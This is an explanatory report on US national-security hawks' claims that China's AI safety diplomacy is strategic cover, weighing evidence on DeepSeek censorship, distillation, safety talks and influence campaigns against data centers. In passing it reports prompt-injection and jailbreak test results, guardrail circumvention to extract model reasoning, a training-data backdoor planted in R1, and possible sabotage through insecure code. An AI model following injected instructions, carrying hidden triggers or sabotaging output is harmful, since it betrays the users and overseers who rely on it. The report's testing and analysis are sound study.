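# US national-security hawks on China's talk of AI safety

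## What do the hawks claim about China's talk of AI safety?

Since 2023 the Chinese government has called for international rules to keep artificial intelligence (AI) safe and under human control. Some members of the US Congress and some analysts in Washington think these calls are strategic cover, meant to hide or advance China's aims in its competition with the United States. Most of them are China hawks, who see the Chinese government as a strategic adversary and favour pressure over accommodation. Both US parties have such members. The hawks suspect the Chinese state, and their suspicion does not depend on what Chinese scientists who warn about AI believe.

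Hawks often treat three separate claims as one: that Chinese AI models spread Beijing's influence abroad, that Beijing enters safety talks to obtain American technology, and that Beijing feeds American fears of AI so that the United States will build less of it. Each claim needs its own evidence. Hawks make all three partly in response to what the Chinese government has published.

### What Beijing has said

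The basic text is the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a short list of principles for all countries from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The ministry asked developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and proposed a testing system based on levels of risk. It also asked countries to share AI knowledge and to "make AI technologies available to the public under open-source terms". It opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs, which is close to what the hawks now accuse Beijing of doing. It also opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. That phrase fits US export controls, which restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.

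Two years later the government expanded these principles into thirteen points in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which describes AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity". One point covers open-source communities that cross borders and the "open flow of non-sensitive technology resources". Another, on safety, covers timely risk assessment, emergency response, and more research into making AI systems interpretable. Open release is also domestic economic policy. The State Council, China's cabinet, stressed the value of a flourishing open-source ecosystem in *Opinions of the State Council* (2025), its plan for spreading AI through the Chinese economy.

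China also proposed a new international body in 2025, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, founded it in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Seven more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed the agreement two weeks later, according to Fudan University (2026).

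The day after the founding ceremony, President Xi Jinping gave a keynote address, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), at the World AI Conference in the same city. Xi urged governments to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", to keep AI "always under human control" and to "forestall loss of control". He also asked them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint Chinese officials often direct at Washington. The speech combined openness, safety and an objection to US restrictions, as the 2023 initiative had.

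An American and a Chinese official can both endorse "safe and controllable AI" and mean rather different things by it. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford University project's collection of specialists' comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies said the speech contained Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. But she noted that "controllability", a much older term in Chinese policy, can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She thought it unclear whether Chinese leaders share the international AI safety community's fear of systems that pursue goals their makers never intended. Testing in China is similarly broad. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that some Chinese institutes check whether a model would help someone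 make dangerous chemicals, and some check for outputs that the government considers harmful to the national image.

### Why the pairing draws suspicion

When a company runs an AI model on its own computers and sells access to it, the company can watch for misuse, refuse a customer, correct a fault or switch the model off. By contrast, anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model (the "weights", numbers that determine how it behaves), run them on their own machines and alter them. Chinese official texts use the term "open source", which strictly would include the training code and data too, but only the weights matter here. Once copies are in circulation, the developer cannot recall them, and users can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards.

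So a state that warns of dangerous AI is also helping to spread capable models that nobody can take back. A hawk concludes that Beijing either does not believe its own warnings or puts something else ahead of them, possibly other countries' dependence on its technology. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in the same DigiChina forum, saw the popularity of Chinese open models as a chance to "cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack", meaning Chinese AI technology from top to bottom. She added that the risk of releasing such models grows with their power, and that Xi was not ready to give them up. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) extended the worry to rules in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, arguing that as other countries adopt Beijing's approach to AI governance, Chinese firms will find it easier to export their models and American firms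 will face higher costs.

Still, promoting open-source models while calling for AI safety proves little alone about China's sincerity. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States needs more open-source models to counter China's, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), and few hawks would infer that the US government is indifferent to the dangers. Governments routinely want a technology to be both widespread and safe. China's 2025 plan also included technical safety guidelines for open-source communities, although guidelines cannot recall a model that has already been released.

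In October 2026 Beijing proposed its own export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Days later a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster announced that two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had completed the registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas (ChinaTechNews, *China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). The rules would not cover foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites and apps. The account added that AI companies could keep selling "as usual" (quoted in Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026). The columnist Catherine Thorbecke took the episode as a signal that Beijing could shut off the flow of models if it chose (*No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, The Straits Times, 2026).

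This supports the hawks' view that open release is a matter of state policy and not just company strategy, but it weakens the picture of a government that spreads powerful models without restraint. The motive remains uncertain. When the first reports of possible restrictions appeared in July, Arcesati could not tell whether officials feared unsafe AI or the loss of Chinese know-how.

### Three claims and what each requires

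**Open models carry influence.** The best-known proponent of this claim is the US House of Representatives' select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (the Select Committee). The House created the bipartisan committee in 2023 to investigate China's conduct and recommend policy. In April 2025 its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, published an investigation of DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable open model had startled investors that January. In the committee's accompanying statement, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), Moolenaar called DeepSeek "a weapon in the Chinese Communist Party's arsenal".

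The claim holds only if Beijing's preferences shape what the models produce, that influence survives when someone abroad downloads a model and alters it, and enough people rely on the result for it to matter. The test for influence through dependence, the kind Schaefer describes, is instead whether users could switch to another supplier if Beijing cut them off or made demands. Evidence about DeepSeek's app also does not automatically apply to its weights, because the app sends users' data to the company's servers, while a copy of the model on an American server need not send anything to China.

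Chris McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, an essay from May 2026, that Beijing treats safety dialogues as a chance to get technology it needs to catch up. McGuire led US–China AI policy on President Joe Biden's National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. The technology most obviously includes chips, but also the abilities of American models. Chinese developers can copy these abilities in part through distillation, which means putting large numbers of questions to a model and training their own on the answers. The White House has accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" of distillation, in a memorandum that Fudan University in Shanghai has summarised.

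For this claim to hold, Beijing must want something from the talks besides safety, and the talks must be able to supply it. Washington could loosen export controls in return for promises about safety, or American experts could give away how their models work while explaining the risks. What Chinese delegates request in the talks is relevant to the first possibility, but it doesn't show that American experts have revealed anything. Distillation alone doesn't support the claim either, because a company that can query an American model doesn't need a diplomatic meeting to copy it.

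**Beijing encourages American fears of AI.** In June 2026 Senator Tom Cotton (2026), an Arkansas Republican, asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign efforts to turn Americans against the data centers that run AI. He relied on the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). The institute, a US think tank that campaigns for American leadership in computing, says China is "seeking to slow the American AI buildout while accelerating its own".

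The hawks describe an influence operation, an organised effort by a state to shape opinion abroad, often while hiding its role. To establish one, an investigator would have to show that the Chinese state produces, pays for or directs the messages, and that it means to slow American AI development. That would not show that the operation works, because Americans may object to data centers for reasons of their own. Cotton and the institute both acknowledge that they do, and mention energy costs and the strain on natural resources. Those complaints have little to do with AI safety. The link to safety comes mainly from a panel on "the existential threat of AI" that Senator Bernie Sanders held in April 2026, where two of the four speakers were Chinese experts with government ties.

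### How the claims come apart

Each of the hawks' claims could be true without the others. If a Chinese model repeated Beijing's position on Taiwan wherever anyone ran it, the Select Committee would be right about influence, but that wouldn't show what Chinese diplomats hope to get from a meeting on AI risk. The diplomats could want only chips, and press for them, without Chinese state media publishing any articles about American power bills. State media could also run such articles even if Chinese models were neutral and the two governments never met.

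The remedies differ too. If the problem is the models, Washington can keep them out of government systems or back American alternatives, as Bessent suggests. If it is the talks, American negotiators can narrow the agenda. If it is covert campaigns, the natural tool is the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work for a foreign government to disclose it. Cotton complained that prosecutors had charged none of the groups in question under the act.

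Each of the hawks' claims could be true even if Beijing's concern about AI is sincere. A government can fear losing control of AI and still prefer that its rival slow down first. Singer and colleagues found similarly mixed motives in the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched in 2025 as the country's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its experts appeared genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, while the state probably supported the association mostly to take part in global discussions. One of those experts, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, was one of the two Chinese speakers on the Sanders panel. Cotton described the pair as Chinese government affiliates. Xue does advise the State Council, so the description is fair, but it doesn't show whether his warnings are sincere or correct.

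### Doubting motives and opposing talks

Many hawks think Beijing negotiates in bad faith but do not rule out talks. McGuire considers an effective agreement out of reach for now, but he accepts a dialogue if it deals only with safety, excludes export controls from negotiation and is paired with much tighter controls. He reasons that both countries would suffer if a terrorist group used AI to build a biological weapon, and that dealing with such risks will eventually take cooperation. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, though alarmed about Chinese influence, allows that the two governments may one day have to negotiate over safe AI development. Analysts writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called Beijing's poor record on earlier agreements "cause for vigilance" but still favoured diplomacy, in part because it lets Washington deliver firm warnings directly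 (CNAS 2026).

Senators do not divide by party on AI talks with China. When the Trump administration announced plans for talks in May 2026, Semafor asked three senators about them. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported the plan, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to it but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, was the most doubtful. He did not consider China a trustworthy partner and thought a dialogue would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. McGuire shares much of Blumenthal's suspicion of Beijing, but they differ over whether Washington can design a meeting that gives nothing away.

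## Do Chinese open models spread Beijing's influence?

*DeepSeek Unmasked*, the Select Committee's report of April 16, 2025, made four findings about DeepSeek. Two are that DeepSeek sends its users' data to China and that its model slants answers to suit the Chinese Communist Party. The other two are that DeepSeek built the model by copying American ones and by using restricted Nvidia chips. Copying and smuggling would be serious, but they have little bearing on influence because they would not make the model's answers propaganda.

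### The committee's findings

According to the committee, DeepSeek's app collects chat histories, device details and how a person types. DeepSeek acknowledges in its privacy policy that the data goes to China, where the law can compel companies to share it with the state. The committee also relied on Feroot Security, a cybersecurity company that had found code on DeepSeek's web login page pointing to China Mobile. US regulators had barred China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, from the American market in 2019. The Associated Press story on the discovery, carried by Fortune (2025), reported only that the code "could send some user login information" to China Mobile.

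The committee conceded that the extent of any transmission "remains unconfirmed", but a paragraph later it wrote that DeepSeek's reliance on China Mobile "ensures" that Americans' data travels over networks the Chinese government controls. So the evidence that DeepSeek sends data to China is good, but China Mobile's role is only a possibility. Tech Policy Press quoted a critic who thought Americans would have to start with "our own environment" before taking the moral high ground. That criticism is about double standards and does not dispute the finding.

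The committee judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used distillation, a form of copying, to build its model. American industry leaders told the committee they had "high confidence" in this. In a letter held in the committee's files, OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had got around its models' guardrails to extract their reasoning, and had used OpenAI models to grade answers and filter training data. The passages in the report do not include the underlying records. The committee called the copying unlawful, although the only rule it quoted was OpenAI's terms of use.

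Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* reproduces a partial answer from DeepSeek. The company said it trained its base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of the pages contained answers from OpenAI's models. It denied deliberately adding OpenAI-generated text in the last phase of that training. But OpenAI had complained mainly that DeepSeek extracted reasoning, which a developer would normally use after training the base model.

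The committee was more tentative about chips, writing that DeepSeek's model "appears to be powered" by advanced Nvidia chips and "reportedly" uses tens of thousands of chips that the United States restricts. SemiAnalysis, an analytics firm, had estimated that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips, half of them H20s, which the committee wanted the government to add to the export controls. Nvidia had designed many of the others to fall just outside the controls of the time. The committee did point to signs of smuggling through Singapore, where the authorities had charged three people. The Commerce Department was still investigating whether DeepSeek had imported chips illegally.

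Moolenaar later obtained records from Nvidia, which he described in the Select Committee's letter to the Commerce Department (2026). They show that Nvidia staff helped DeepSeek train its V3 model efficiently on H800 chips. DeepSeek was not on any US blacklist at the time, and Nvidia treated it as an ordinary commercial customer.

The 2025 report ends with two recommendations. The longer one is to widen export controls and enforce them more strictly, including by giving more money to the office that runs them and rewarding people who report violations. It also calls for the federal government to stop buying Chinese AI models and keep them off its devices. The other is to prepare for "strategic surprise" by having agencies monitor China's progress toward highly advanced AI and write contingency plans for it.

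In *DeepSeek Unmasked*, the committee did not discuss safety diplomacy, whether talks with Beijing on AI risk or China's proposals for global rules. When it raised safety, it meant standards and tests that US agencies would develop. The committee did not examine whether China's safety diplomacy is strategic cover, so the report is not evidence for that claim.

### Where the 85 percent comes from

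News reports soon repeated a figure from the committee, which had written that, according to outside reporting, DeepSeek's chatbot alters or suppresses 85 percent of its answers on topics the party considers sensitive. The Taipei Times (2025) gave the figure as up to 85 percent of the chatbot's responses, without mentioning sensitive topics. Tech Policy Press kept the restriction to sensitive topics but wrote that the answers "were censored or contained misinformation", although the test behind the figure had not checked for misinformation.

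Ian Webster, head of the software-testing company Promptfoo, ran that test in January 2025 and described it in *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*. Webster started with questions on subjects such as Taiwanese independence, the Cultural Revolution and Xi Jinping, then used software to expand the set to 1,360, with about twenty on each subject. Webster sent the questions to DeepSeek's R1 model through OpenRouter, a service that passes queries on to AI models. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skipped this step when it gave a canned refusal, so Webster counted every reply without reasoning as censored. There were 1,156 of them, or 85 percent.

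The figure therefore measures refusals on a list that Webster wrote to provoke them, not how often ordinary users meet censorship. Webster had also not yet tried the list on an American model, which might have refused some of the prompts too, because some asked for help with illegal acts. One asked how to get around media restrictions to broadcast pro-independence messages in Taipei. The refusals were also inconsistent. When reporters from the technology site Ars Technica tried a few of the prompts for *The questions the Chinese government doesn't want DeepSeek AI to answer*, R1 gave a detailed answer to one that Webster's test had counted as refused.

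Even so, DeepSeek's model did give canned replies, and the one Webster printed recited the party's position on Taiwan almost like an official statement. The committee called the censorship "a calculated effort" to expand China's control over global information, and it could also point to Chinese regulations that require AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values". Those regulations explain why a Chinese company would train its model this way, but they do not show that Beijing wanted the censorship to reach foreigners. Webster suspected that DeepSeek had done the bare minimum to satisfy the authorities.

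### What changes when a company runs the model itself

If an American software company downloads R1's weights and runs them on its own servers, DeepSeek does not receive the questions that the company's employees ask the model, so the committee's finding about data does not apply.

One of the two layers of censorship that the committee described also disappears. The automatic filter that erases answers belongs to the service DeepSeek hosts, while the other layer consists of biases built into the model. When the German broadcaster DW asked about Taiwan in English, the chatbot wrote a 662-word analysis, which said that Taiwan in practice operates as an independent state. Seconds later the service deleted the answer and suggested another subject. In *Echoes of Power* (2025), a comparison of ChatGPT and DeepSeek, DeepSeek responded to twelve questions only by suggesting a change of topic. The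 researchers thought the block was in the web interface, not the model.

The built-in biases come with the weights. R1dacted, a study described by the Asia research institute CEIAS, found censorship even when R1 was run locally. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, tested R1 on a local machine, on the servers of the model-sharing site Hugging Face and in DeepSeek's app, and found what the party calls "guiding public opinion" in all three. This practice aims to control the whole account that people receive, not just to delete unwelcome facts, and a fluent, detailed answer can do that better than a refusal.

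The American company could retrain its copy. Coders have posted modified versions of DeepSeek's models that they describe as uncensored, and Webster easily got past the original refusals, for example by presenting a question as part of a novel. But a model that has stopped refusing may still give the party's version of events. In *Guided Intelligence*, Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency reported that developers who built on Chinese models consistently struggled to remove the guidance. A company that uses R1 to sort invoices can probably ignore this, but one that builds a homework helper would need to check what the answers leave out.

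Political training might also affect work that has nothing to do with politics. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike published a test in which it ran downloaded R1 weights on its own computer and asked the model for code. According to CEIAS, R1 wrote insecure code about 19 percent of the time. The likelihood of severe flaws rose by up to half when a prompt touched on subjects the party dislikes, such as the Uyghurs or the Falun Gong religious movement.

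In the January 2026 letter, Moolenaar cited this result as proof that the model changes its output for people it identifies as the party's enemies, and he asked the Commerce Department for rules on the use of Chinese models in American industry. CrowdStrike could not explain the effect. It could be deliberate sabotage, or an unintended side effect of a clumsy attempt to make the model avoid certain subjects. In either case the flaw is in the weights, so running the model on an American server does not remove it.

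### What later tests found

The US government began publishing its own measurements in September 2025. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives. Like Webster, CAISI used questions on politically sensitive subjects, as noted in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). The rates are lower than the ratio might suggest. V3.1, the newest of the three, followed misleading party talking points in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

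The language of the question made an even larger difference in CAISI's December report on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In Chinese, the model agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points, roughly the same share as the most censored DeepSeek model. In English the share was 7 percent, and in Spanish and Arabic CAISI found very little censorship. CAISI had expanded its set of questions, so these scores are not comparable with September's. If other models follow this pattern, people who use them in Chinese are much more exposed to the party's talking points than the Americans the Select Committee worries about. The low scores in Spanish and Arabic also don't fit well with a campaign to win over developing countries.

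Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the September results as evidence that American AI "dominates". CAISI is part of a government with an interest in that conclusion, but independent researchers have found similar problems. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton put 145 politically sensitive questions to four Chinese and five American models and repeated the experiment more than 100 times. The Chinese models systematically dodged the questions or distorted the answers, according to The Daily Perspective's *Inside the Black Box* (2026). In August 2026 the ratings company NewsGuard tested seven Chinese chatbots on ten false claims that Chinese state media or pro-China accounts had promoted. The chatbots failed to debunk the claims 53 percent of the time, according to Mediaweek's *Study* (2026).

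Other results are less consistent with disciplined propaganda. A researcher at the Internet Governance Project (2025) questioned R1 on two days in January 2025 and got answers that plainly contradicted official positions on several sensitive topics. The researcher was puzzled that NewsGuard, testing R1 at about the same time, had a far worse impression of it. Chang, Weener and Chen (2025), in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, found that DeepSeek favoured China but also rated some Western leaders highly. The wording of a question can evidently change the result considerably, and short audits with a handful of prompts deserve less weight than the larger studies.

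CAISI's security tests, often cited alongside the censorship results, measure how easily attackers can misuse a model. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks such as handling email, can come across instructions that an attacker has hidden in a message. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those built on leading American models. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. These weaknesses are a reason for companies to be careful, but they are little evidence of Beijing's influence because criminals anywhere can exploit them.

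They are also not a fixed trait of Chinese models. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the publicly known attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that June, although it resisted CAISI's own attacks less well than closed American models did. CAISI ran the weights on its own servers and left the model's safeguards in place. Its published evaluations of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro include no censorship results, so its evidence on censorship comes from models released in 2025, which are several generations old by the field's standards.

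### Whether the answers change opinions

All these studies measure what Chinese models write, but the hawks' claim about influence depends on what users believe afterwards, which none of the studies measures.

Experiments show that chatbots can shift people's political preferences. Scientific American describes a study in which more than 2,000 American adults talked with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Their preferences moved a couple of percentage points toward the chatbot's candidate. The wider research covered more than 20 models, including DeepSeek. But the researchers had set the chatbots up to persuade, which goes well beyond giving a slanted answer to someone who happens to ask about Tibet.

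*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer, and concluded that a model's existing slant can shift the attitudes of American users. But the study was not about China, and Americans may react differently to a Chinese model whose views on Taiwan they already distrust. There is good evidence that Chinese models carry the party's positions, but so far no direct evidence that these positions have changed foreign opinion.

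### The argument a year later

The Select Committee returned to the subject on April 16, 2026, exactly a year after the report, with a hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Censorship had become a minor theme, and the witnesses argued mostly about how Chinese companies had become so good.

In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026), Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, described a state-backed campaign of theft. Mahmood cited the American developer Anthropic, which had detected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Chinese developer MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of those exchanges. Mahmood stated as fact that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack to create R1, but also quoted the committee's judgment from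 the year before that this was "highly likely."

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a centrist think tank, agreed that the distillation campaigns were serious and that the United States should prevent them. But Chan (2026) told the committee that distillation does not fully explain China's progress. Chinese developers publish research that American scientists recognise as original, much of it on ways to get more out of scarce chips. One such technique activates only part of a model for each piece of text.

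Mahmood's main argument against this was that Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind American ones, and that independent innovation would be very unlikely to produce so regular a gap. But the gap would also stay the same if Chinese and American companies were improving at the same speed. Chan listed several causes that probably work together, including greater efficiency, smuggled chips, computing power abroad and distillation. Neither witness could say how much distillation contributes, and Mahmood admitted that it is hard to estimate.

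Mahmood said little about Chinese open models as a channel of influence and worried more about China tampering with American models. A Western researcher had planted text in public code that DeepSeek later collected to train R1, which gave the researcher a hidden way past the model's safeguards. Mahmood feared that Chinese intelligence could do the same to an American model on a larger scale, but gave no example of China having done so.

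Chan took the spread of open models more seriously, as a matter of market share. Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, and Airbnb's customer service agent relied heavily on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Downloads are a poor measure of political influence, because people rarely ask a customer service agent about political subjects such as Taiwan. They are more relevant to dependence. Beijing cannot switch off a copy that already runs on a company's own servers, but it could withhold later versions, and the company would then need another supplier. American companies also release open models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma, but Chan considered the selection too limited and suggested financial incentives for developers to release more.

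The two witnesses also recommended different policies. Mahmood asked Congress for a task force against distillation, security standards for AI developers and more money for CAISI. Chan supported selective export controls but thought most of the effort should go into American energy, research and open models. Chan also urged Washington and Beijing to consider common safety protocols, because an attacker could split a task between American and Chinese models so that no single company would notice.

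## Is Beijing using safety talks and American fears to gain on US labs?

Outsiders have to infer why a government agrees to a meeting or runs a news story. Hawks who say Beijing wants to use safety talks to get technology rely mostly on how Chinese diplomats have behaved. Those who say Beijing feeds American fears of AI rely on news stories, social media accounts and tax filings.

### What happened in Geneva

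McGuire begins with the Geneva meeting of 2024, the only official US–China dialogue on AI risk under Biden. He says Washington sent leading technical experts, who outlined the dangers they thought the two countries most shared, while Beijing sent diplomats, who complained about US export controls on chips. He concludes that the Chinese government regards such talks as a way to close the gap with American AI. In May 2026, he put that gap at eight months.

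McGuire expects no useful agreement for now. China has long refused serious arms control with the United States, and he considers its record on the commitments it did make poor. Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and they think Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Chinese leaders also never experienced anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, after which Washington and Moscow signed their first nuclear agreements within nine months. McGuire thinks Beijing would treat any limit on its AI as arms control, and that nobody could verify the limit anyway. In 2024 the two countries agreed that a human would always make the decision to use nuclear weapons, but he doubts they would give up any other military use of AI.

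McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's mind. Washington could loosen its chip controls and hope Beijing responds in good faith, wait for a disaster that frightens both governments, or apply "maximum pressure", which he favours. That means closing the loopholes that let Chinese companies buy, smuggle or remotely rent American chips, or make their own with American equipment. He estimates that this could widen the American lead to eighteen or twenty-four months, because China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as US companies this year. He argues that a government that far behind would want limits on American AI badly enough to accept some on its own AI, and would fear punishment if it cheated.

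The history of arms control helps show whether Beijing would keep a promise, but not whether it enters talks to get technology. McGuire's main evidence that it does is the Geneva meeting, and what happened there is ambiguous. The Chinese complaints show that Beijing wanted looser export controls, but Chinese officials say the same in many other settings, including the 2023 initiative. McGuire does not report that China got any chips as a result of the meeting, and a government hoping to learn how American models work would presumably have sent engineers.

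McGuire also writes that Beijing "has long sought" a dialogue on AI safety. Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China on Biden's National Security Council, remembers it differently. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a conversation published as the two presidents met in May 2026, he said that the Biden team had pushed hard for the subject and that Beijing at first gave it "the cold shoulder". In his account, Chinese officials were unhappy about export controls, among other things, but became willing to discuss AI safety once they saw that the world expected the two powers to lead and that they would give up little by talking. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, thought the Americans were again the ones pushing for it in 2026, though he had no inside information.

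The two former officials may be describing different periods, and Beijing could have become more interested in talks after 2024. But if it had seen safety talks as a route to chips from the start, the Americans probably wouldn't have needed to press it so hard to take part. Gewirtz's account fits better with a government that joined reluctantly and used the talks to air a grievance. Gewirtz also noted that Chinese regulators have forbidden their own companies to buy some Nvidia chips, partly because they fear giving Washington leverage. McGuire can reply that Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly called the controls the biggest constraint on their AI.

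Sheehan, who favours talks, described the most concrete way they could leak something useful. Learning how to test a model for a dangerous ability can indirectly help a developer build that ability. Sheehan still thought the two countries could safely share fairly general information about testing, and saw good reason to, because Chinese labs test for the gravest risks much less than American labs do. This supports choosing the agenda carefully, as McGuire wants, more than it supports Blumenthal's doubts about meeting at all.

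The White House has worried more broadly about who writes the rules. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. The White House also predicted, in a line the Bitcoin Policy Institute quotes, that the country with the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards". Chinese success in those bodies could help Chinese companies sell their products, as Wong and Fedasiuk fear, but it would not give them American chips or models.

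### What the influence campaigns amounted to

Much of the alarm about Beijing using American fears comes from a May 2026 paper by Sam Lyman, head of research at the Bitcoin Policy Institute and a former speechwriter for Bessent. Lyman described three sources of foreign influence: Chinese and Russian state media; a network of US nonprofits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman who lives in Shanghai; and the charities of European billionaires.

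The state media evidence is easy to check because the outlets publish under their own names. In October 2025 the broadcaster CGTN blamed data centers for a jump in US energy prices, and in March 2026 *China Daily* ran an article about Americans' soaring electricity bills. Lyman contrasts this coverage with policy in China, where the state pays up to half the energy costs of AI data centers. The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but he cites only a few items, on a subject that American news outlets cover constantly. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that Chinese state media seemed much more interested in promoting China's own data centers.

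OpenAI published evidence of covert activity on June 10, the day Cotton sent his letter to the Justice Department. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that the company had banned, but does not say how many accounts there were. The operators of one cluster probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They asked ChatGPT, in Chinese, for English comments and comic strips about data centers pushing up household electricity bills, and fake accounts then posted this material on X. The operators of the other cluster attacked US tariffs and technology policy, and asked for cartoons that showed Trump but never Xi. Their vocabulary suggested links to China's police, but OpenAI could not establish who employed them.

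Hardly anyone noticed the posts. OpenAI found no evidence that the data center material had spread meaningfully beyond the operation's own activity, and it placed the tariff campaign in the lowest category of a scale of how far such campaigns spread. Even Rosen (2026), who accuses Beijing of interference in the commentary *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, conceded that the campaign "seems to have had little effect".

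In August X announced a similar finding. About 200 of 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts had posted on AI and energy, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns X, both need data centers, so they have reason to blame foreigners for opposition to them. OpenAI's admission that the campaign failed is more believable for that reason.

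The attempts were real, and they have a precedent. In 2022 covert Chinese accounts attacked an Australian company, Lynas, over its plan to process rare earths in Texas, which would have reduced dependence on China. OpenAI saw the same tactic in the attacks on its reputation. A contractor serving provincial governments is part of the Chinese state's propaganda business, but its work does not prove that leaders in Beijing ordered a campaign against American AI. *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), a brief from the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), recommended sanctions on such contractors, which would at least fall on the people responsible, and also suggested tighter export controls.

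Republicans in Congress were making stronger claims before OpenAI published its findings. On June 4, members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee said there was "strong evidence" that Chinese-linked campaigns were partly behind local opposition to data centers (Portuondo 2026, *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*). They drew on Lyman's paper, as Cotton did a week later.

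On July 21 Representative Lance Gooden of Texas and five colleagues also asked the Justice Department to investigate. Their letter, published by Rep. Lance Gooden's office (2026), cites Lyman's paper, a sequel to it and OpenAI's findings. The three letters from Congress share one main source, so they are not three separate warnings. Gooden was more careful than the committee, writing only that the reporting "raises questions". A footnote to his letter mentions a Fox News report that the Justice Department had begun a grand jury investigation of Singham's funding of left-wing groups. Prosecutors can demand bank records, so they may learn things that Lyman could not.

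### Where the money comes from

In his letter, Cotton (2026) described a network of foreign actors "led by the Chinese Communist Party" and later wrote that charities tied to the campaign had put more than $2 billion into US advocacy groups. Lyman, Cotton's source, had traced that money to six charitable bodies with foreign ties, including those of the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss and the Oak Foundation, founded by the British billionaire Alan Parker. A reader of the letter could easily take the $2 billion for Chinese money. It paid for many kinds of advocacy, such as climate campaigns and lawsuits against fossil fuel companies, much of it unrelated to AI.

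Lyman took the total from Americans for Public Trust. The group's director, Caitlin Sutherland, gave Congress a larger figure in February 2026, $2.7 billion of foreign money in the US nonprofit sector, and named Wyss and another European donor, Christopher Hohn, according to the House Ways and Means Committee (2026).

A more relevant figure comes from the American Energy Institute, a nonprofit that promotes fossil fuels, which found that twelve groups opposing data centers had received more than $39 million from foreign donors, mainly Swiss, British and Danish. That is about 2 percent of $2 billion, and it is what the groups received from abroad, not what they spent on fighting data centers. Lyman's clearest example is a Wyss Foundation grant of $1,255,000 to the educational arm of Americans for Financial Reform, one of more than 230 organisations that signed a letter in December 2025 demanding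 a national moratorium on new data centers. Lyman connects the Oak Foundation to China through its support for groups trying to make Chinese infrastructure projects abroad greener, one of them based in Beijing, but that money was flowing towards China.

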